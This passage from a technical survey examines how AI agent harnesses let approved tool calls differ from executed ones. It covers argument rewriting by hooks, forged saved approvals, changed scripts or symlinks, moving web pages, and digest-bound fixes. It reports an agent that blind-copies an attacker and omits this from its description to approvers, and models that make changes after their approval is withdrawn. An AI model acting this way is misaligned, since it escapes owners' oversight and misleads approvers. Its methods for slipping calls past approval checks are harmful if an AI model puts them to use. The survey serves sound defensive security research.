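A harness loses this protection if the check and the executor don't use the same parsed object. OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that can run commands on its owner's devices, accepted each command in two forms, as a single line of text and as a list of separate words. The approval check could examine one form while OpenClaw ran the other, according to *CVE-2026-26325 Detail* (2026) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The flaw affected only configurations in which a companion device ran the commands and OpenClaw asked for approval of any command missing from a list of approved commands. Version 2026.2.14 rejects a request if the two forms don't match.

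GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026) records a second case in OpenClaw. OpenClaw trimmed spaces from the parts of a command, displayed the resulting text for approval, and used that text to identify the approved command. It then ran the untrimmed version, so the program that ran could differ from the one the approver saw.

In both cases the first and fourth conditions hold, since the software reads the command twice and nothing compares the readings. The second doesn't hold, because the two versions differ from the moment someone writes the request, and nobody changes anything after the check. There is no race, so this isn't strictly a TOCTOU gap, but as with Watson's wrappers, the check approves one value and the executor uses another.

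A person who approves a call also reads some version of it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's server send the user a question. When Kodathala and colleagues tested this feature in the protocol's Python toolkit, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical questions, and both payments went through after the user's side accepted. The protocol's specification tells developers to use another method for sensitive requests. If a developer uses these questions as an approval step anyway, the acceptance isn't tied to a particular payment.

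The agent itself can also supply the version of the call that an approver sees. In another of their tests, an agent emailed a report to the right person, blind-copied an attacker, and left the copy out of its description. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all allowed the email when they saw only the description, and all refused it when they saw the recipients taken from the call.

### When something alters the arguments after the check

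Many harnesses let developers attach hooks, pieces of their own code that run at set points around a tool call. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook can block a call or rewrite its arguments before it runs.

This conflicted with Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer decides on many calls in place of the user. According to Claude Code's documentation, the reviewer examines the arguments the model wrote, not the ones a hook substituted. Claude Code can therefore refuse the rewritten call. The model may then send the rewritten version as a new call, which the reviewer can examine. If the new call matches the rewritten version exactly, the hook runs again and may still refuse it, but Claude Code discards any further rewriting, so the version that runs is the one the reviewer saw.

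However, in the terminal and editor sessions where users see an explanation of this refusal, a hook from the user's settings or a plugin can usually rewrite file writes and shell commands without triggering the refusal. Such a hook could change the path or content in the file-write example.

A rewrite after a check meets the first and second conditions, and also the fourth if nothing reviews the result. Whether it meets the third depends on who wrote the hook. A user's own hook has the user's authority, and the user has no reason to get around their own rules, but a stranger who writes a plugin might. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar arrangement in CrewAI, a framework for building agents, where a later hook can change arguments that an earlier one approved. They rated the problem low in severity.

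Changing a tool call before the check is harmless and can even help. Claude Code turns shortened and relative paths into full ones before any hook runs, so a hook that protects a folder receives the full path however the model wrote it. The opposite order caused another OpenClaw flaw. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53831* describes how the program checked arguments before the command shell expanded the wildcards and variables in them.

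### When an approval points to a saved call

Because people can take minutes or days to answer an approval request, harnesses often save the call, stop, and resume when the answer comes. The answer may contain little more than "yes" and an ID number, which the harness uses to look up the arguments. In Watson's terms, the approval has become an indirect argument, and the harness fetches the real arguments after the person has read them.

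In Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for adding AI models to web applications, approving a tool call takes two requests. The first ends with a question for the user, and the second brings back the answer and runs the tool. In the usual chat setup, the server keeps no record between the two and rebuilds the conversation from messages that the user's browser sends. The SDK's *Tool Approvals* warns that this makes the history "client-controlled input".

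All four conditions can hold here. The software reads the arguments once to ask for approval and again to run the tool, and in between, the arguments are on a machine that the server's owner doesn't control. The user has a reason to edit them if the server can do things the user can't, such as query a company's database, because editing lets the user, rather than the model, choose the arguments. At first, nothing compared the two readings. According to Vercel's notes for version 6.0.202, earlier versions ran approved calls from this history without checking that the arguments had the right form or that the tool needed approval.

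The newer version checks both. A browser can still forge an approval for arguments of the right form, so these checks don't prove that anyone approved those particular arguments. To prevent this, developers have to turn on an optional signature. The server then rejects any call whose arguments changed after it signed the approval request, according to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError*. TanStack, another toolkit for web developers, also has a mode that rebuilds pending approvals from the browser's history, and its documentation gives a similar warning.

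Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) had the same weakness. NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026) reports that the framework didn't compare the arguments in a confirmation with those in the original tool call. Someone able to insert events into the session history could forge a confirmation and run a tool without authorization. Google scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating.

Kodathala and colleagues tested eight frameworks for this kind of substitution, using a stand-in for the model so that the results didn't depend on any one model's behavior. They asked whether someone could change what ran after the approval, either by resuming a paused run through the documented interface or by writing to the saved data. A framework passed if it resisted both attacks and got a partial result if it resisted only the first.

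| Framework | What runs after the approval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The approved arguments, and it rejects a resumed run with different ones | Pass |
| AutoGen, for running code | Exactly the approved code | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | Arguments that stay on the server | Pass |
| Google ADK | The original arguments, unless someone edits the saved session | Partial |
| LangGraph | Whatever the saved run contains when it resumes | Fail |
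| Agno | Whatever the saved run contains when it resumes | Fail |
| Pydantic AI | Arguments from a history that the caller supplies | Fail |
| CrewAI | The arguments as later hooks leave them | Fail, low severity |

The security researcher Arun Kumar had already reported the problem in Agno versions up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it over a network connection in a later version, 3.1.3, the latest they tested.

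To exploit a failure in this table and change a call, an attacker first needs access to the saved run or to the interface for resuming it. In many applications, only the developer's own server has that access. The audit tested each framework's default behavior, and a careful developer can close several of these gaps. The team also wrote test procedures for three commercial coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor) but didn't run the tests.

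A harness can also save a call safely by checking it again after reading it back. When another program runs Claude Code without a user present, a hook can defer a tool call until that program has an answer. The session stays on disk for 30 days by default, and someone could edit it in that time. But the hook runs again when the session resumes, so it checks the arguments that Claude Code has just reloaded.

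The permission can also change during the wait. *CONTINUITY* (2026) gives the example of someone revoking a permission after the check has relied on it. The arguments still match the approved ones, but the approval is out of date. In the paper's design, the executor rechecks the current permissions before acting.

### When the check comes too early or too late

A model produces a tool call piece by piece, and a harness can receive the pieces as they arrive. If a harness began checking a file write as soon as it had the path "notes/summary.md", it could approve the write before it had received all the content.

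Of the designs considered here, only this one lets the model itself supply part of the call after the check. The model can't change text it has already produced, but it can still decide what the rest of the call will contain. The second and third conditions both hold, and the model is the party that can write. The fix is to check the call only after the model has finished writing it. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* does this by moving each call from a "streaming" state to a "complete" one before approval can be requested. This is evidence that one toolkit gets the order right, but the flaw itself remains hypothetical here.

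The opposite mistake, running a tool call before checking it, did reach users. PraisonAI, another agent framework, offered a hook that its documentation presented as an approval step. According to Corgea's *npm PraisonAI AgentLoop onToolCall approval runs after tool execution*, the framework called the hook only after running the tool. If the hook refused the call, PraisonAI reported that it had rejected the tool, even though the tool had already run.

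### Permissions that cover later calls

A standing permission is easy to mistake for a rewritten call. PraisonAI stored approvals by tool name and ignored the arguments. GitLab's *GHSA-ffp3-3562-8cv3* (2026) describes how a user who approved one harmless command, such as listing a folder, in effect approved every later command in that run. *CVE-2026-60087* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes the same fault in file writing. After a user approved a write to "notes/summary.md", the agent could write to any other path the process could reach without another approval.

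The model issued a second call, and the framework never checked its arguments, though from the outside it looks as if the approved call changed. The framework read those arguments only once, for use, so the first condition fails. In Anderson's terms, the check wasn't always invoked. Protecting the first call's arguments wouldn't help, because they never changed, so the permission itself has to be narrower.

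Yang Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a study of Claude Code, makes this distinction formally. Write G for a permission the user grants and c for a later call. D_G(c) means that G covers c. E(c, σ) is the set of things that c actually does when the computer is in state σ, and Perm_G(c) is the set of things that G allows it to do. An approval has failed if the harness runs c without asking again and

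¬D_G(c) or E(c, σ) ⊄ Perm_G(c).

The first part describes a call that the permission didn't cover, as in PraisonAI, and the second describes a permitted call that had effects beyond those allowed.

Wang's example of the second kind is a developer who approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves the selected changes to a project's history. The project has a script that selects all changed files before each save. When the agent later runs the approved command, the save includes an edit the developer never meant to include. This happened in 9 of 20 runs. It isn't a TOCTOU gap either, because the script was there from the start and nothing changed between the approval and the use. Wang set up the script for the experiment, so the figure doesn't measure how common such scripts are in real projects.

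The boundaries in this definition are partly a matter of choice. Wang assumes that a permission doesn't extend to later sessions or to other agents unless the settings allow it, and counts it as a failure when Claude Code lets the permission carry over. A user who expected it to carry over wouldn't consider that a failure.

### Bad rules and hostile programs

A check can also read the right arguments and judge them wrongly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands, 69.0% to 98.6% of which were fragile, depending on the kind of evasion.

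The system-call race does apply to programs that an agent starts. If the file-write tool is missing, the agent might run a script to write the file instead. The harness can check the script's text and run exactly that text, but the script can still start two threads to win Watson's race against a supervisor that answers with a continue response. The threat there is untrusted code, as Lutomirski insisted, and it is the same whether or not a model wrote the code.

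### How far the comparison holds

Rashidi argues for treating all these problems as one. After reviewing 39 papers on the security of coding agents, he traced many faults to authorization that software checks once and then trusts "forever". These faults include permissions that outlast their purpose, files and web pages that change after an agent reads them, and tool descriptions that change after a user accepts them. Researchers who study them separately may miss that the problems share a fix, which is to check again immediately before use.

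Saved calls very closely resemble system calls. The ID number in an approval acts as a pointer, and the saved conversation acts as shared memory. Anyone who can edit that conversation can change a call's arguments after the check, as Watson's second process did. The comparison fits standing permissions less well, because the software never checks the later arguments.

Lilienthal and Hong stress that defenses from operating systems are designed for programs that run in a predictable order, whereas an agent makes a new plan for each request, and its tools offer no standard way to combine a check and an action into one step. In their tests with the messaging service Slack, the gap between consecutive tool calls averaged 1.70 seconds. The longest of Watson's typical windows for wrappers inside the kernel was 4.7 microseconds, about 360,000 times shorter. An approval that waits for a person can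 take far longer than either, so an attacker may not need precise timing.

A model can only produce more text, which becomes a new call. It can't reach the harness's memory, so it can't change an argument there at any moment, as a second thread could. The comparison with system calls misleads most when people picture the model as such a thread. A developer who does this might work hard to keep the model away from the harness's memory but leave the saved conversation open to anyone who can resume it.

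The table compares the four kinds of argument. A literal tool argument is one that the harness parses once and keeps in its own memory. The last row covers paths, web addresses and the IDs of saved calls.

| Kind of argument | Read twice? | Can someone else write to it in between? | Can a party with a reason act in time? | Is there no comparison? | Do all four hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value in a register | Yes, from the kernel's saved copy | No | Another thread is running but can't reach the copy | Yes | No |
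| Data behind a pointer | Yes | Yes, any thread or process that shares the memory | Yes | Yes, unless the kernel reuses the checked copy | Yes, in an unprotected filter |
| Literal tool argument | Yes, from one parsed object | No, unless a hook or a tool can reach the harness's memory | Usually not, because the model is waiting | Usually | No |
| Tool argument that names something else | Yes, if reading includes following the name | Often, by whoever controls the file, page or saved call | Often, since the wait can last from seconds to days | Usually | Often |

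## What can change behind a tool call whose text stays the same?

A harness can run exactly the call it checked and still act on something the check never covered. This semantic race is possible because many arguments, such as a file path or a database record number, are only names, and what they refer to can change between the check and the call.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, wrote down the condition for web pages, and it fits any indirect argument. Let a be an action, and let Bind(a, s) be the particular object or value that a refers to when the outside world is in state s. If s₁ is the state at the check and s₂ the state at the use, the flaw occurs when

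s₁ ≠ s₂ and Bind(a, s₁) ≠ Bind(a, s₂).

The second part matters most, because a page or folder can change in many ways that don't affect the action.

Who can make the change depends on what the argument names:

| What the argument names | An outsider | Another agent or user | A process the agent started |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file or script | Only with access to the computer or a shared folder | Yes, if they share the folder | Yes, if it can write to the folder |
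| A web page | Yes, the site's owner | Sometimes, if users can edit the page | Rarely |
| A button or price on a page | Yes, through the page's own code or an advertisement | Sometimes, as in a shared spreadsheet | Rarely |
| A database record | Only with an account that can write to it | Yes | Yes, if it can use the agent's account |
| A tool | Yes, whoever runs the tool's server | Yes, if they can edit the settings that list the tool | Yes, if it can edit those settings |

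A process the agent started is often the most likely of the three to change a file, since it runs on the same computer and may have the same rights as the agent.

### Files and scripts

A single command can depend on several names. When a user approves a command that runs a script, the computer searches a list of folders for the program and starts it in a working directory, and the program then reads the script from a file. OpenClaw, the personal assistant that sometimes ran a different version of a command from the one it had checked, has had a flaw at each of these steps.

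In the simplest case, the contents of a script change. According to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026), someone could get approval to run a script, rewrite the file, and have OpenClaw run the new contents under the old approval, all without changing the command's text. VulnCheck's *Script Content Modification via Mutable Operand Binding in system.run* classifies this as a TOCTOU race and lists every OpenClaw version before 2026.3.8 as affected.

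A model can't edit a tool call that is awaiting approval, but if it keeps working in the meantime, it may be able to change what the call does by using another tool to edit the script the call runs.

In GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026), the working directory's path could be a symbolic link that led somewhere else by the time the command ran. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists a third case, in which the list of folders changed after the approval and OpenClaw ran a different program.

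OpenClaw's file tools had similar races. NVD's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026) describes one in the code that writes files for a sandbox called OpenShell. An attacker could swap a symbolic link during the write and make the file land outside its permitted folder. Version 2026.4.22 fixed the flaw. According to OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, OpenClaw now works out where the path leads, refuses unsafe links, and writes the file with functions confined to the permitted folder. The confined functions probably matter most, because the other two measures are still checks made before the write.

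The maintainers' advisory scores this flaw 6.0 out of 10 and rates the race as hard to exploit, while OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), last modified in July, scores it 8.4 and rates the race as easy to exploit.

The same release fixed a race in file reads that could expose data from outside the folder. According to OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026), OpenClaw now verifies the file it has opened before returning the contents. Opening the file first and checking it afterwards avoids a second lookup of the path, as it does in an operating system.

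OSV's *GHSA-xvx8-77m6-gwg6* describes an earlier flaw in which code inside OpenClaw's sandbox could redirect a file write after the host software, which runs outside the sandbox, had approved it and before the file reached its final place. The file could end up outside the approved path, though still within the container's view of the file system. An agent's sandbox holds the programs the agent runs, so that code could have been a downloaded package or a script the model wrote. Version 2026.3.11 fixed the flaw.

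Santos-Grueiro collected 17 patched flaws in which an approval did not cover what an agent product then did. Thirteen were in OpenClaw, two in the code editor Cursor and two in Claude Code. In five of them, something changed after the approval. Three are the script, working-directory and program cases above. In the fourth, OpenClaw ran a waiting action after its owner had tightened the policy. The fifth involved a tool server in Cursor.

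In the other 12 cases, nothing had changed, and the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments the user couldn't see. The vendors labeled four of the five cases where something had changed as TOCTOU races, and none of the 12, so they seem to use the term consistently. By this count, most approval failures aren't TOCTOU gaps. But so many of the cases come from OpenClaw that the proportions may reflect that product more than agents in general.

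### Actions taken before any check

Two flaws in Claude Code are harder to classify. When a user opens an unfamiliar project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it, because a project can contain code and settings that affect the agent. NVD's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) reports that versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user accepted. CVE Program's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) reports that in versions before 2.0.65, a hostile project's settings could make Claude Code contact a server the attacker chose before asking the user, which could leak the API key that gives access to the user's Anthropic account.

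Rashidi calls the first flaw a "trust-boundary race" of exactly the kind TOCTOU researchers study, because the software could act before the user decided. He points out that both flaws concern the period between opening a project and the trust decision taking effect.

But in a TOCTOU gap, a check's result goes out of date before the action. The first of the four conditions fails here because Claude Code used the project's code or settings without an earlier check. The project's files could stay the same throughout, and the attacker had nothing to do after the user opened the folder. The official records are consistent with this, as they class one flaw as code injection and the other as insufficient protection of credentials. Santos-Grueiro's survey also leaves out actions that ran without any approval.

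The repair is also different, because Claude Code had to wait for the user's answer before using the project. Rechecking the project just before use wouldn't have helped, since the user hadn't yet made a decision to recheck. These flaws are the same kind as the one in PraisonAI's approval step, which ran only after the tool had finished. In Anderson's terms, the check wasn't always invoked.

### Data that changes between two tool calls

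In the OpenClaw races, software or a person makes the check. But often the only check is the model's reading of the data. Lilienthal and Hong built a set of test tasks, TOCTOU-Bench, to measure how often agents rely on data that might have changed since they read it.

Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, a suite of 97 test tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack environments. They removed the tasks designed to test prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in data) and those that needed fewer than two tool calls, which left 66. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls that completes it correctly. They went through these sequences by hand and marked a task as exposed if one call read something and a later call depended on it staying the same.

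In one task, for example, the agent must find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads their messages and posts a reply. If Alice deletes her question after the agent reads it but before it replies, the agent still posts its answer.

By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were exposed. A high count is unsurprising, because almost any useful task involves reading something and then acting on it. The count measures how often agents depend on earlier readings, not how often the data would change or whether a change would do harm.

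They then tested three defenses, using GPT-4o as the main model:

| Defense | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Exposed plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State integrity monitoring | Labels risky pairs of tools in advance and halts a call that completes such a pair | Found 25% of exposed cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the agent's own plans |
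| Tool fusing | Replaces a risky pair of calls with one combined tool | Cut the average window from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |
| All three together | | Cut flawed trajectories from 12% to 8% |

A trajectory is the sequence of steps an agent actually carries out.

Rewriting had little effect, probably because the requests were so specific that the agent had few other ways to do the task. It didn't expose any task that had been safe.

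The monitor missed most cases because GPT-4o had labeled the pairs from the tools' descriptions alone, without the user's request or the agent's plan. It seems to have raised few false alarms, however. Lilienthal and Hong also report its AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. For a detector that only answers yes or no, this is the average of the share of exposed cases it catches and the share of safe cases it leaves alone. On the reference sequences the score was 0.62, so

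(0.25 + share of safe cases left alone) / 2 = 0.62,

which makes that share about 99%. But only ten of the tasks were safe, so this is weak evidence.

The fall from 12% to 8% is also weak evidence, because out of 66 tasks it is a drop from about eight to about five, which could easily be chance.

The 12% is also hard to reconcile with the earlier figures. Hand labeling found 55 of the 66 original plans exposed, or 83%, yet only 12% of the trajectories counted as flawed before the prompts were rewritten. The two percentages can't measure the same thing, and Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The 12% may count only what the monitor caught. The monitor detected 14% of the exposed cases in the agent's plans, or about eight tasks, and eight is 12% of 66. If so, both the "before" and "after" figures leave out most of the exposed trajectories.

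Tool fusing had the clearest effect. In the example runs, though, the monitor brought in the combined tool only after the model had read the data and written its next call. The combined tool read the data again and acted at once, which explains the short window, but the model had already made its decision from the first reading. A change between the two readings can still go unnoticed unless the combined tool compares them, and the paper doesn't describe such a comparison.

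Even the shortened window is long by operating-system standards. Watson's longest window, for Systrace with Sudo's rules, was about 0.13 milliseconds. In the simulated Slack environment, the unprotected gap of 1.70 seconds is roughly 13,000 times as long, and the fused gap of 0.07 seconds is still about 500 times as long. The comparison is limited because Watson's attacker shared memory with the program under attack, while someone interfering with a Slack channel needs access to the channel. When Lilienthal and Hong ran all three defenses together on the 66 tasks, the window shrank by a similar amount, from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Nobody tried to exploit the gap in either test.

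In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) had a second program interfere with 16 operations of the kind agents perform on computer systems, such as restarting a job or revoking someone's access. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In the main test, the requests came from a script rather than a model, and the second program was timed to change the data between the check and the write.

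Software that wrote to the database without checking made an unsafe change in 45.5% of 3,520 trials. Software that reread the record, checked it and then wrote in a separate step had the same rate, because the interference came after that check too. The rate depends on how many harmful changes the experimenters included, so it isn't an estimate of real-world risk. The equal rates do show that a fresh check gives no protection against a change that comes just after it.

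A change behind a tool call doesn't always make the call unsafe. For example, an agent might read that a saved copy of some data has passed its tests and decide to put it into use. Going ahead is unsafe if the copy then fails a later test, but still fine if someone only updates an audit field in its record. The change was harmless in this way in 1,600 of the paper's 3,520 trials. A count of exposed tasks like Lilienthal and Hong's can't separate harmful changes from harmless ones, and a defense that stops at every change will stop a lot of safe work.

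### Web pages that move under the agent

An agent that uses a web browser looks at a page, takes several seconds to choose an action, and then clicks. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an advertisement on the Forbes home page can load late and cover the place the agent was about to click, so the agent opens the advertisement instead. A person would usually notice and wait. This gap is between looking at a page and making a single click, whereas Lilienthal and Hong studied gaps between one tool call and the next.

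Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. They built the pages for nine cases themselves, with changes scheduled in advance, and took the other five from real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets.

| What changes | Example | Built cases | Real sites | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 3 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
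| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 4 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 2 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

Seven agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, withstood the layout changes but failed the remaining nine.

The difference came from how the agents click. The seven click a position on the screen, so they hit whatever is there at the time. The three refer to an element in the page's underlying structure, such as a particular link, and if that link has gone, the click usually fails instead of hitting something else. How an agent reads the page matters less. Midscene reads the structure too, but it clicks by position and failed every case. Referring to an element doesn't help when a price changes, because the "buy" button stays the same.

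These failures vary in seriousness. In two of the real-site cases, the task is to report the current price of Apple shares or bitcoin, and an out-of-date answer counts as a failure, though a person reading out a fast-moving price would often be slightly late too. An expired password is a nuisance because it stops the agent from logging in, but it doesn't bypass any rule. The purchase above the user's limit is more serious because it breaks an explicit condition.

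The study assumes that the attacker controls a site the agent visits. Such an attacker could also mislabel a button from the start, without a race. The race therefore helps the attacker most when they control only part of a legitimate page, such as an advertisement.

As a defense, Jiang and colleagues had the browser record changes to the page while the model was choosing an action. Just before the click, their software checked the record, and if anything relevant had changed, it canceled the click and alerted the user. They tested this on one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI, running each case ten times. Every case led to a failure in at least one run without the defense and in no runs with it. The defense added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

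The check and the click are still separate operations, because browsers offer no way to freeze a page. The remaining window between them was about 0.13 seconds, compared with around ten seconds of planning. In a stress test that aimed changes at this window, one strategy succeeded twice in 1,000 attempts and another three times.

The perfect score in the main test is partly due to the test's design. Every case involved a change to the page, so software that stops at almost any change would probably pass. Advertisements and other dynamic content change constantly on real sites, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this will cause unnecessary interruptions. They don't report how many, or how often the protected agent finished its task.

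### Does the model notice?

Jiang and colleagues tried an easier defense, adding a warning to the agent's instructions to watch for changes, and found no measurable improvement. Prompt rewriting also did little in Lilienthal and Hong's tests. A general warning doesn't give the model any information about what has happened since it last looked.

Santos-Grueiro tested what happens when the model does get that information. Five models worked through 18 tasks that involved making lasting changes, such as updating a support ticket. Their instructions said that they could make a change only while the approval, and the conditions under which someone had given it, still held. Partway through, the experiment withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. In some runs the model received no signal, and in others it received a factual notice. The table shows how often it completed the task without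 authorization:

| Model | No signal | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some of the requests.

Some of the silent changes were impossible to detect, so those failures can't be attributed to the models. But in 14 of the 36 runs, the model could have found the change with tools it already had. GPT still went ahead in eight of these 14 runs, Sonnet in nine, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable's provider answered 11 of the 14, and Fable went ahead in six of those.

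When the models had a tool for checking whether the approval still held, only GPT used it reliably, calling it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Unauthorized completions fell to two for GPT, but only to 22 for Sonnet.

A notice also has to arrive before the model acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the model had sent the preparation step and the final change together, so the notice came too late to stop the change. Stronger models mostly do the right thing when notified in time.

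Ordinary tests of agents can miss such changes. Santos-Grueiro also took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an existing benchmark, and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change to the database. In all 12 runs with GPT, Sonnet, Fable and Gemma, the agent still made the change. Every run received full marks because scoring depends only on the final contents of the database.

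### Tools that change after approval

A tool's name is itself an indirect argument. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server supplies a list of tools and their descriptions. The model uses the descriptions to choose a tool, and the user may approve a tool based on its description. A later call contains only the tool's name and its arguments. Whoever runs the server decides what code runs under that name, and can change the code or the description weeks after the approval.

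Cursor had a flaw of this kind on the user's own computer. Santos-Grueiro's survey includes a case in which a user approved an entry in the settings for a tool server, someone later edited the command in that entry, and Cursor ran the new command under the old approval. The settings are stored in a file, so a process the agent started might be able to edit them too.

A name can also lead to the wrong thing from the start. In one of the two Claude Code flaws in the same survey, the user had approved a plugin at one fixed version, but Claude Code used the latest code from a branch (a separate line of development) with the same name. Nothing changed between approval and use, so this wasn't a TOCTOU gap.

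How often tools turn harmful after approval is unclear. Rashidi cites a study that found "tool poisoning", meaning harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description, in 5.5% of 1,899 MCP servers. He also cites a test of seven programs that connect to such servers, most of which didn't check descriptions for hidden instructions. But a description can be harmful from the start, in which case approving the tool was a mistake. Neither study, as Rashidi reports it, counts tools that were harmless at approval and changed later.

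Software could detect a changed tool description by comparing it with the one the user approved. Changes to the code behind the tool are harder to detect, because a remote server can replace that code while keeping the description the same, and the agent's software can't inspect the code.

Rashidi treats changed tools as an example of a broader problem, that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". He offers this as an interpretation of the research, not a measured result, and it is one of four root causes he proposes. For MCP, he considers it secondary to the main cause, which is that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data. He also found that papers on TOCTOU gaps and papers on MCP don't cite each other, although a defense developed for one problem might work for the other.

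The diagnosis fits tools well, since an approval may have no end date. It fits the OpenClaw file races and the browser clicks less well, because the software or the model relied on its check for seconds at most. His remedy is to check again immediately before use. That would catch a tool description that changed last week, but in Zheng and colleagues' database test, a separate check just before the write failed as often as no check.

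## How can an agent's software make sure the approved call is the one that runs?

The harness has to remove one of the four conditions for a TOCTOU flaw. Which one it can remove depends on whether the argument is direct or indirect, and on how far apart the check and the execution are. Checking again just before a write doesn't help if the data can change after that check, as Zheng and colleagues' database test showed.

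### Keeping one copy of the call

For direct arguments, the harness can parse the model's text once, apply any changes it needs, and then make the resulting object read-only. The policy check examines that object, and the executor runs the same one. This removes the second condition, because nothing can change the value between the check and the use.

The check has to come after every step that can change the call, including any hook that rewrites arguments.

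A read-only object protects against ordinary hooks and mistakes elsewhere in the harness, but not against a plugin that runs inside the harness and can replace the executor. It therefore also matters who is allowed to install such code. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, an organization can make Claude Code ignore all hooks except its own and those from plugins it requires. Anthropic also documents a hook that stops a changed settings file from taking effect during a session.

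The approval should cover everything that determines what the call does. In one of the OpenClaw flaws that Santos-Grueiro collected, a request ran with different environment variables, the settings a program inherits when it starts. OpenClaw now ties the approval to the command's arguments, working directory and environment.

### Tying an approval to a digest

If someone approves a call on another device or a day later, the harness can't simply keep one object in memory. It can instead remove the fourth condition by comparing a digest of the call it is about to run with a digest of the approved call. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data gives a different digest, and with a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same digest.

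European payment rules already work on this principle. The code that a customer enters to confirm an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes. Kodathala and colleagues applied the idea to agents in a system called ASU:

1. The agent sends its tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent can't control.
2. The gateway converts the call to a standard form, stores it and computes its digest.
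3. The gateway writes a description from the stored call, and the user reads it on their phone.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that includes the digest and a nonce, a random number for use only once.
5. The gateway verifies the signature, marks the approval as used and runs the stored call.

The standard form is necessary because the same call can be written in several ways, for instance with its arguments in a different order, and each would give a different digest. Let C(q) be the standard form of a call q, and H the function that computes the digest. Suppose an approval contains the digest h, the nonce n and an expiry time τ. At time t, the executor may run a call q′ only if

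H(C(q′)) = h, t ≤ τ, and n is unused.

The digest catches changed arguments, while the nonce and expiry time stop anyone from using the approval twice or long afterwards. ASU also runs its own stored copy, so nothing the agent sends later can affect the call.

In 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attacks adapted from AgentDojo, ASU stopped every substituted call and every reused approval. Approvals that weren't tied to a call stopped none of them. ASU's success in the scripted trials was expected, because they tested rules it was built to enforce. Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for analyzing security protocols, to prove that an approval fits only one call and works only once, under three stated assumptions.

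The software must keep its record of used approvals outside the saved run. In five audited frameworks, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, restoring an earlier copy of the run also restored the unused approval, so the call could run twice. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a gate that marks a one-time permission as used in a separate ledger before running the call.

If a remote service carries out the call, that service should do the comparison. Otherwise, something between the harness and the service could still change the arguments. In one version of ASU, the gateway issues a short-lived signed token containing the digest, and the service verifies the token itself.

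The agent also mustn't be able to create approvals itself. Yang Wang built a similar token for Claude Code using a secret key. The token stopped a second agent from using the first agent's permission, which had happened in 18 of 19 runs without it. But the prototype kept the key in a file that the agent's account could read, so an agent that found the file could have forged a token. Wang acknowledges this and says a real product would need to keep the key out of the agent's reach.

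### When an approved script changes

Suppose a person approves the command "./publish.sh", which runs a script that uploads a website. The command names the script but doesn't contain it, so a digest of the command stays the same if someone rewrites the script. The harness therefore needs a digest of the script's contents as well:

1. When the person approves the command, the harness reads the script and stores its digest with the approval.
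2. Another process edits the script so that it uploads a private folder too.
3. Before running anything, the executor copies the script to a place that only it can write to and computes the copy's digest.
4. The two digests differ, so the executor refuses and asks for a new approval.

If the digests match, the executor must run its own copy, because going back to the original file would be a third, unchecked reading.

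According to Santos-Grueiro, OpenClaw fixed its script flaw by comparing the script with a snapshot taken at approval. When a user approves a plugin at a fixed version, Claude Code now similarly checks that the downloaded code has the approved commit ID, which is a digest. Cursor asks for a new approval if the settings entry for a tool server changes. A harness can likewise store a digest of each tool description and ask for approval again if the description changes. It can keep the code behind a remote tool at the approved version only if the provider keeps numbered versions and does not change them.

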